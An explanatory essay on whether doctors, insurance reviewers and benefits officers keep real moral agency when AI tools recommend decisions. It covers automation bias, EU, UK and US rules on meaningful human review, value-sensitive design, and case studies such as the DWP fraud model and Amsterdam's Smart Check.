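# Can moral agency be preserved when AI assists decisions in healthcare and public services?

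## What moral agency is, and how AI advice can weaken it

Moral agency is the capacity to notice moral reasons, weigh them, act on them and answer for the result. Doctors, nurses, insurance reviewers, benefits officers and social workers use it every working day when they decide whether other people get treatment, money or protection. Many of them now make these decisions with a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. They still sign the decision, so it is formally theirs, but it is harder to say whether they have made it in any fuller sense.

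In one invented case, a hospital doctor is examining a man of eighty with a fever and a cough. Software has analysed his X-ray and blood results, and her screen shows a diagnosis of pneumonia and a recommendation to admit him for intravenous antibiotics. While she listens to his chest, he mentions that his wife has dementia and is at home alone. In a second invented case, a benefits officer opens a mother of two's request for an urgent payment, which a fraud model has marked as high risk. The address on her form does not match the one on file, and a note further down explains that she left a violent partner last week.

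### Review, override and the rubber stamp

Both systems are decision support, meaning AI that gives a score, flag, diagnosis or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Both also keep a human in the loop, so nothing happens to the patient or claimant until a person, the reviewer, approves it. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, call this participatory oversight. They contrast it with supervisory oversight, where a human on the loop watches the system act and can step in. For example, software would order the antibiotics itself while a doctor watched.

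An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, as when the doctor sends her patient home with tablets or the officer pays. One obstacle to overriding is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. A rubber stamp, by contrast, is approval from a person who lacks the time, knowledge, authority or will to refuse. Unlike the radiologists, who looked and were misled, an officer with a few minutes per file may not look at all, or may look, disagree and approve anyway.

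The label "decision support" is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI system influences decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* says that AI has "effective decision influence" when its output changes which options a clinician considers, how she ranks them or whom she regards as eligible, regardless of who formally decides. The EDPS goes further and says that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that it is running an automated system and apply the corresponding safeguards.

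### The four parts of moral agency

Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and whom others can hold accountable. They also cite the American Association of Colleges of Nursing, which divides moral agency into awareness of an ethical issue, a moral choice and action on that choice. Together these definitions cover noticing an ethical issue, deciding what to do and answering for the decision. Weighing should be treated as a separate part of moral agency, because a person can notice every relevant fact and still badly misjudge how the facts compare.

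The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, in which people are responsible for an action when the psychological process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. The process must be receptive, meaning it recognizes reasons in an intelligible pattern, and reactive, meaning it can turn a reason into action. Someone who would refuse a basketball ticket at $1,000 but buy it at $2,000 is not receptive in this sense, because their responses form no intelligible pattern. Critics ask why Fischer and Ravizza demand so much less reactivity than receptivity. Still, the core of the account gives anyone who signs off an AI output a usable test, which is whether they would have signed anyway if the reasons had been different. An officer who would stop the payment whatever the note contained fails this test because they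 are not responding to the note.

The same literature explains why a count of overrides cannot measure moral agency. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, though some philosophers deny that he is responsible and others deny that he had no alternative. Likewise, a doctor who studies the X-ray, thinks about the wife at home and admits the patient has exercised moral agency, even if she agreed with the software and her hospital would have reversed any other choice. Her override count would be zero whether she had judged a hundred cases this way or approved them all without thinking.

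AI advice can steer attention away from things a doctor would otherwise notice. Once the screen shows pneumonia and a treatment, the doctor is left deciding which antibiotic to use, and a remark about a wife at home sounds like small talk. *Human-centered design of artificial-intelligence-assisted work systems in healthcare* (Schlicht, 2025) presents a thought experiment about a university hospital whose documentation system flags departures from guidelines, and flags more of them as it learns that strict feedback improves adherence. In this scenario, staff gradually respond less to individual patients. The thought experiment shows how the damage could happen, but not how often it does.

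The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has designed its fraud checks to guard against a related risk. A model screens requests for advances, which support new claimants until their first Universal Credit payment, and refers high-risk requests to an employee who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no risk rating, is not told that the model made the referral, and receives high-risk requests mixed with control cases. The employee therefore has to work out independently what matters in each file.

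Value judgments may already have been made before a person reviews an AI's advice. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted chemotherapy regimens into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Regimens can trade length of life against comfort in different ways, so ranking them requires a judgment about what comfort is worth, and a doctor may mistake that judgment for a medical fact. Fraud flags also involve value judgments, because somebody has to choose how many honest claimants an agency may delay for each fraud it catches. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authorities chose to treat non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor for childcare-benefit fraud. An officer who sees only "high risk" cannot reconsider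 such choices.

Sometimes a reviewer notices a problem with an AI recommendation, weighs it, and still does not act. The EDPS names two causes: fear of the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, and a feeling of being unqualified to challenge it. *Why care resists coding*, citing Grote and Berens, adds that clinicians may follow AI to avoid legal liability, without much confidence in it. *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that when practitioners defer despite having reasons to question the output, oversight remains formally intact but loses its substance.

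Besides courage, a reviewer needs some sign of when to resist AI advice. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI with an MRI scanner. Radiologists learn the scanner's known faults, and they can pause the scan when they see that a patient has failed to hold his breath. AI outputs mostly come without such warnings, so wrong outputs are hard to tell from correct ones.

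Answering means giving reasons to the person affected and accepting blame or correction. In the Dutch case, this failed almost completely. When the system flagged a parent, a civil servant had to review the file by hand but received no information about why the score was high. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud and, Amnesty International found, for years gave them no answers about what they had supposedly done wrong. The British design has a smaller problem of the same kind. It hides the flag from the officer, which helps him notice but makes it harder for him to answer. He can explain his own decision, but he cannot tell the claimant why the department picked out her request.

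AI advice may also change people's sense of responsibility for their decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants said that physicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, but some acknowledged that AI recommendations could subtly influence how responsible they felt.

### Autonomy, liability and accuracy

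Autonomy is closely related to moral agency, but the two are not the same. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, which takes both competence and authentic values. A benefits officer who applies a rule he would have voted against gives up some autonomy, but he can still read the note, apply the rule fairly and explain himself. A doctor can act entirely on her own values and never ask about the wife. However, Ulrich and colleagues report that the American Nurses Association equates moral agency with moral autonomy, understood as freedom from constraints that hinder ethical action.

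The law can hold someone responsible for a decision they barely made. US physicians owe patients care that meets professional standards, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. A doctor who accepted a recommendation with little thought may be just as liable as one who considered it carefully. Scholars use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Liability can also change how people use the advice. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an AI tool for recommending drugs and found that legal ambiguity would lead them to avoid its outputs.

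Moral agency is also different from accuracy. A doctor who copies a correct diagnosis without looking at the X-ray exercises no moral agency, while one who thinks hard may still get it wrong. The EDPS conflates the two when it defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions.

A model's measured accuracy can, however, depend on human judgement. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an officer refuses the payment, so the model would look perfect if officers refused everything it sent them. Evidently they did not, because for some age groups the model referred requests more often than for the comparison group, while officers confirmed a smaller share of those referrals as fraudulent.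 The department decided to retrain the model. This kind of check works only to the extent that officers judge referrals independently.

### Why both jobs need discretion

Both jobs require judgement as well as rules. Medical guidelines summarise the evidence on a condition, and hospitals add instructions for local circumstances. Mansi and colleagues explain that physicians depart from guidelines when a hospital has no MRI machine, or when a patient's beliefs, values or circumstances call for something else. Physicians must also balance a drug's efficacy against quality of life. Their duty is to the particular patient. Even if patients with pneumonia should generally be admitted, admission may be wrong for a man who cannot leave his wife alone until someone has arranged care for her.

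The benefits officer is a street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who apply policy to individual people with some discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes what Lipsky called the "essential paradox" of this work. Officers must treat everyone equally by following rules fixed in advance while also responding to individual cases, and each aim interferes with the other. Discretion can also lead to biased or arbitrary treatment by unelected officials, which is one reason governments want algorithms.

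Lipsky and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon give one reason to keep officials' discretion, which is that no rulebook can cover every case, so officials have to interpret. Better information processing might shrink that problem. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka gives a reason that holds even with better technology. Officials differ in their moral dispositions, and these differences correct and complement one another. Some officials question instructions, and a few blow the whistle. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI threatens this variety. An officer who overrides a fraud flag because of a note about a violent partner is doing the interpretation Lipsky and Simon had in mind, while Zacka's point is closer to an office in which different officers would catch different notes.

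### Can the AI be the moral agent?

Most writers on medicine and public administration reject the idea that if a reviewer loses moral agency, the machine gains it. Schmitz and Bryson give a reason that does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Bureaucracies hold people to account through rewards and penalties, which work because people have a lasting aversion to losing liberty, status or income. Engineers can build an AI system that responds to incentives, but nobody can reliably deter it, because the engineers or an attacker can just as easily remove the response or wipe the relevant memory.

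Other accounts base moral agency on what goes on inside the agent. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* follows the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino in holding that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not committed to their outputs or guided by reasons, and that randomness in generating text is not choice.

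Scholars disagree about whether an AI system can be a moral agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the capacities moral agency requires. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They suggest that a trained rescue dog can do good or evil, and so count as a moral agent, without being responsible for what it does, and that people can "censure" a harmful program by modifying or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that deleting a program is a take-down, which no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. They add that treating the AI as the responsible party can hide the fact that no person is responsible, which they call an ethics sink.

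Their deterrence argument proves slightly less than they want, because something that cannot be punished might still act for moral reasons. It does show that such a thing cannot take the reviewer's place in a system that depends on accountability, which is what matters to the claimant waiting for an explanation.

### Six views and five questions

Many laws and professional codes rely on a qualified person to make the final decision. Advocates of value-sensitive design would identify the values of the people affected and turn them into requirements for the technology. Defenders of meaningful human control want the whole system to respond to human moral reasons, with every outcome traceable to a responsible person. Green favours institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and win public approval before any officer sees its output. Others would reserve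 some decisions for humans however good AI becomes. Opponents of all these approaches think AI should decide wherever it is more accurate, because patients and claimants need correct decisions more than they need a human to make them.

Five questions divide them:

- Can professionals tell when the AI is wrong?
- What happens to human review inside working hospitals, insurers and public agencies?
- Does relying on AI wear away skill and moral judgement?
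- Who takes the blame, and who is liable, when a decision does harm?
- Which designs keep the reviewer thinking?

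## The case for a qualified person with the final say

The most common safeguard for AI-assisted decisions is a rule that a qualified person must make or approve the final decision. Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind for government algorithms alone. Lawmakers, regulators and doctors' associations favour the rule for several reasons, none of which depends on the person predicting better than the software.

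### Why a person should decide

A model can use only the facts in its inputs. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA places the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. If a fraud model worked the same way and had no input for domestic violence, it would give the same score to a mother who had fled her partner and to a fraudster with a false address. A benefits officer who read a note about the violence could tell them apart.

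The officer's review can help even if he is less accurate than the model overall. Suppose the model is right in 90 files out of 100 and the officer overrides it in six. If four of his overrides are correct, he fixes four errors and adds two, so together they get 92 files right. If only two are correct, they get 88. For a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, review improves accuracy whenever more than half of the overrides are correct. The required share can be lower when one kind of error does more harm. If wrongly refusing a payment does three times as much harm as wrongly making one, overriding the model in order to pay is worthwhile if more than a quarter of those overrides are correct.

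A person can also hear what the claimant has to say, including things that nobody thought to record. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A right to be heard does little for claimants unless the person listening can change the result.

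Finally, a person can answer for the decision. A doctor can give her reasons, accept correction and lose her licence, whereas nobody can reliably deter a program, as Schmitz and Bryson argue. A government that gives the doctor the final say can rely on medicine's existing training requirements, licensing boards and malpractice law instead of inventing a new system of accountability for each AI product.

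### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the best-known version of the rule. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

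An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer, so the quality of the review matters. Rijo reports that EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review is not enough. This means an agency whose officers approve every score without reading it is still making automated decisions.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but kept the weighting secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.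 If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judges did not define "strongly". The case also involved three separate parties, so it is less clear that the ruling covers a fraud flag that an agency produces for its own officers, although the judges read the word "decision" broadly.

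How often people follow a score is also an imperfect test because, like an override count, it cannot separate careful reviewers from careless ones. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a better approach in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it. The ICO said that year that reviewers must "weigh-up" and "interpret" a recommendation, which comes close to asking for moral agency.

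Regulators do enforce Article 22, at least in clear cases. In October 2026 the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced that the Dutch authority had fined Uber almost €825 million. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case offers little guidance on how good a review has to be when a hospital or benefits office does have a person review decisions.

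### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the quality of review. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 14 requires the company that makes such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital or agency using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

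Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI. The maker must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it, but the article does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers follow wrong advice, or to reduce that number. The "necessary support" in Article 26 might include enough time for each file, but the article never mentions time, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. The drafters were more exact about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

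Adding a reviewer can take a system outside Article 22, but not outside the AI Act's high-risk category. datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk, so having it does not change their classification. The European Commission's example is a system that assesses unemployment benefit claims and makes a recommendation. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the high-risk category covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so it probably includes the benefits officer's fraud model.

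None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for benefits systems on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the later group, and software that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray would normally be a medical device. Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, though public authorities have a separate rule. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic tool for years without coming under Article 14.

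### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement.

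The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A benefits office may now automate a significant decision if it tells the claimant about the decision, lets her make representations and contest it, and has a person intervene when she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so hospitals have less freedom to automate than most benefits offices.

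The regulator has tried to say what "meaningful" requires. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
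- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

Meaningful human involvement is required in every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. The example leaves out how long the manager spent on the data and whether he has ever decided against a warning, which are the details that would distinguish a review from automatic approval.

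The guidance is also still a draft, according to the ICO's website. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Insurance denials and clinical AI in the United States

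The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate how health insurers refuse to pay for care. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial before the insurer refuses a claim, or advance approval for a treatment, as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

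The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI making the final decision to deny care. An earlier version from the Arizona Legislature barred AI from denying claims, but the final text doesn't mention AI. The final text is therefore broader in one respect, since the director cannot simply defer to a nurse or an outside contractor either. It also lets insurers approve claims automatically, which is reasonable if the main danger is that patients go without treatment. However, the two sections of the law set no minimum time for a review and contain no penalty of their own.

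California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, names AI explicitly. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so SB 1120 is more specific than Arizona's law about what the reviewer must look at. The AI tool may not base its determination on group data alone.

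The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, takes a similar view of AI in patient care. In its 2023 principles, it calls for a person to intervene at set points in any clinical decision that AI influences, and for the physician's judgement to come in earlier as the potential for harm rises. It also opposes making the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment. These are policy positions and do not legally bind hospitals.

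### Five conditions for real review

Together, these texts describe what a reviewer needs in order to do more than sign off on the system's recommendation. She needs the competence to judge the case, knowledge of where the system tends to fail, and information about the person and the grounds for the recommendation. She also needs enough time to use that information, the authority to refuse, and freedom from penalty for refusing.

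In the table, a duty is something an organisation must provide by law. Guidance is weaker but can still matter in court, because a review that falls short of it may not count as human involvement under the GDPR or the British test.

| Condition | GDPR | EU AI Act, once its duties apply | UK rules | US state insurance laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Guidance | Duty | Draft guidance | Duty |
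| Information | Guidance | Duty | Draft guidance | Duty in California; nothing specific in Arizona |
| Time | Nothing specific | Only "necessary support" | Review must come before the decision takes effect; no minimum length | Individual review; no minimum length |
| Authority | Guidance | Duty | Draft guidance | Duty |
| Freedom from penalty | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | 2019 regulator's text | Nothing specific |

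The weakest rows are time and freedom from penalty. The clearest statement on penalties comes from the ICO, which wrote in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's summary, that reviewers should be confident that nobody would punish them for overriding the system. These two conditions may also be the most expensive for employers, who would need more staff to give reviewers more time per file and would have to accept that some of the overrides they protect will be wrong.

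The hospital doctor does fairly well by this list. She is trained, she has examined her patient and heard about his wife, and she can send him home with tablets. She may have no sign that the software has misread this X-ray, and her time depends on how many other patients are waiting. Freedom from penalty is the most doubtful condition, because if she sends the man home and he gets worse, the record will show that she overrode a recommendation to admit him.

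The benefits officer is in a worse position. He has the authority to pay, but his screen shows "high risk" without any reasons, and he has only a few minutes. If his managers track the fraudulent claims he pays but not the honest ones he refuses, refusing will usually be safer for him. DWP's design removes some of this pressure by hiding the risk rating. That is hard to reconcile with the ICO's draft, under which a reviewer should understand the system's outputs. DWP could reply that its officers decide each request afresh rather than review an output.

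If the officer refuses the mother's request without opening the note, the decision probably counts as automated under the EU and British tests. In the EU it would be unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applied. In the UK it could be lawful, but the mother would be entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions. However, the agency's records will show a human decision, so to claim those safeguards she would first have to establish that the review was token, which she can hardly do from outside the office. An openly automated refusal would have given her clearer rights under data protection law, although benefits law may offer her a separate appeal.

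Supporters of human review can reasonably reply that this is a failure of enforcement. The rules already exclude token review, and an agency could give its officers more time, show them the reasons for the AI's recommendations and protect them when they override those recommendations.

But all five conditions concern what an employer provides. The case for giving a person the final say also assumes that someone who has all of this can notice when the software is wrong and override it correctly often enough to do more good than harm. None of these laws requires an organisation to test that assumption. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were qualified, and wrong suggestions still misled them. If reviewers' overrides introduce more errors than they remove, giving people the final say will make decisions less accurate, even if regulators enforce the rules strictly.

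## The case for designing systems around human values

Before a benefits officer opens a flagged file, other people have decided what the model checks for, how many claimants it flags, what the screen shows and how many files he must finish that day. Those decisions largely determine whether he can do more than accept the model's output. Advocates of value-sensitive design want developers to make these choices deliberately, considering the values of the people affected, instead of relying on a reviewer to correct problems at the end.

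The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s, and moral agency was part of it from the start. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace its roots to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human and machine agency and what their analysis implied for the features of computer systems.

### Values, stakeholders and features

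In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as something a person or group considers important in life. They focus mainly on values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness and autonomy. To design for these values, designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and experiments to learn what people care about and how they behave, which may differ from what they say. In technical investigations, they study how a system's features help or hinder a value, and build features that support it better.

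An early project on web browsers shows how the three fit together. Friedman's team began with the value of informed consent and split it into five criteria, among them that people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. The team then checked how browsers had handled cookies, the small files by which websites recognise visitors, between 1995 and 1999. The default setting still accepted every cookie, and no browser included information about the harm a cookie might do. So the team built a sidebar for the Mozilla browser that listed cookies as websites set them. After trials of the new design, the team added a further criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many consent requests click through them without thinking. An officer who has to type a justification for every file could also start doing so without thinking.

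The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who use neither but are still affected. Friedman and her co-authors complain that designers of medical records systems often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little weight to patients' privacy. In the benefits office, the officer is a direct stakeholder and the mother waiting for her payment is an indirect one. Because almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritizing people whom a system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

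The case for designing systems around human values rests on the claim that a system's features make some values easier to realise and others harder. An office calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability but makes privacy difficult. Features do not determine everything, because people also find their own uses for tools, such as prying with a screwdriver, though a tool's features limit those uses. Likewise, an officer whose screen shows only "high risk" can still search the file for the note about a violent partner, but the design makes this harder.

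### From a value to a testable requirement

Nobody can program "autonomy" or "fairness" directly, so the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed an intermediate step. Delft Design for Values (2018) explains that engineers build a "value hierarchy", in which they translate values into norms (commands or prohibitions) and norms into design requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* uses autonomy as its example. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one resulting requirement is to show every available option with its advantages and drawbacks.

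Van de Poel calls the downward step specification. In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, he defines it as making a value specific enough to guide decisions in a particular context. In the other direction, each requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value. The steps are not logical deductions, so two competent teams could start from the same value and arrive at different requirements.

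Suppose a benefits agency applies this approach to its fraud model. The value at the top is the officer's moral agency, which matters here mainly because claimants have an interest in someone considering their case. The norm is that the officer can reject a flag for good reason, such as a fact that innocently explains the mismatched address. Each condition for real review then becomes a design requirement, except competence, which comes from hiring and training. The officer's ability to explain his decision afterwards is also a design requirement. The requirements and figures below are invented for illustration.

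| What the officer needs | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The agency caps the number of files per officer, so that each gets a minimum review time | Officers judge a sample of files at their own pace, without flags; the average time sets the minimum |
| Evidence | The screen shows what raised the score beside the claimant's own explanation | Officers receive pairs of test files that differ only in the explanation; their decisions should differ too |
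| Authority | An officer can pay without a manager's approval and with no more typing than a refusal takes | An observer times both routes |
| No penalty | Managers leave override counts out of appraisals and do not discipline anyone for a reasoned override that proves wrong | An auditor compares the appraisals of officers who override often and rarely |
| A way to answer | The officer records a reason in plain words | Claimants read a sample of reasons and say whether they could contest them |

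An agency can use the paired files to test whether an officer is responsible in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. An officer could agree with most flags and still pass.

The time requirement also limits how many files each officer can handle. If careful reading takes 12 minutes on average, an officer can read 35 files in a seven-hour day. If the model sends each officer 60 files a day, they have only seven minutes for each. The agency must then hire more officers, flag fewer claimants or admit that it has dropped the requirement. An on-screen countdown would be cheaper, but an officer can wait for it to end without reading the file.

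Some requirements conflict. Showing the officer why the model flagged a claimant helps him challenge the flag, but it gives up the independence that DWP protects by hiding its flags. Friedman and her co-authors advise designers to treat such conflicts as constraints on the design, and only rarely as a choice of one value over another. The software could ask the officer for a provisional decision before showing him the flag and the reasons for it. Only experiments can show whether that order improves decisions.

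The "no penalty" row concerns management, not software. Even if a developer delivers everything else in the table, a manager can undo it with one remark about an officer's override rate. Value-sensitive design therefore has to cover the organisation as well as the product, which its founders accept. It also lets a manager who wants to halve review times see which norm he would be giving up.

### How little of this health AI has tried

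There is hardly any evidence that value sensitive design changes what reviewers do, though the method sounds sensible. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) searched the medical database PubMed for work from 2022 and 2023. They kept only nine of 819 publications, even though they included studies that contained elements of the method without using its name.

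Six of the nine studies identified values, but only two also analysed the setting and built prototypes. Most concentrated on values that matter to individuals or to professional practice, especially trust. Organisational values such as employee well-being, and societal values such as equity and justice, rarely came up. This gap is a problem for reviewers because time and freedom from penalty, the two conditions on which the law is weakest, depend on the organisation. A study that covers only whether doctors trust a tool will probably miss both conditions.

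In one study using this method, researchers asked 17 patients, clinicians and designers about a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can discuss end-of-life care with them in time. They found five "values collisions", including disagreement over who should receive the prediction. In response, the design team prioritized looking at other workflows and making clear that the prediction was only for identifying patients who needed that conversation. In another study, the 13 obstetricians interviewed wanted a model to use as many variables as possible, but thought that only people should weigh certain facts about a patient's circumstances. The hospital doctor is in a similar position when her patient mentions his wife.

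As Long and colleagues summarise them, none of the nine compared a tool built this way with a similar tool built without it. Showing that the method improves anything would require such a comparison. The reviewers searched a single database and may have missed relevant work, but they conclude that they "cannot yet recommend broad uptake" of the method's principles in health AI studies, and call for more thorough research instead.

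Work outside the review has the same gap. In 2024, Schlicht brought together 25 researchers, officials, union and employer representatives, and others to plan how developers could build ethical and working-conditions criteria into healthcare AI. They began work on several tools, including a checklist for AI's effects on workplace stress, but nobody had yet tried the tools in a real project. In the public sector, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, still pose the research question of how to verify that a finished system contains the values its designers intended.

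### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The most detailed record of an attempt to build public values into a fraud model comes from Amsterdam. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city followed guidelines for "responsible AI". It consulted the people affected, turned fairness into a measurable requirement and tested the result. These are the main steps of Friedman's method, though the city did not use her label.

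When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late during the investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

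The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and saw no democratic control over the algorithm. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. In March 2022 it told the city to stop. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

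The resulting model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. A woman who has just left a violent partner may have an unusual number of addresses for an innocent reason. The developers excluded gender, nationality and postcode, and chose a type of model that lets people trace each score to the characteristics behind it. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

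*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes how three employees handled each flagged benefit application. One checked whether it merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision, so no one was refused a benefit because of a flag alone. Staff also received instructions and training to counter automation bias. On paper, this is more human review than most laws on the subject require.

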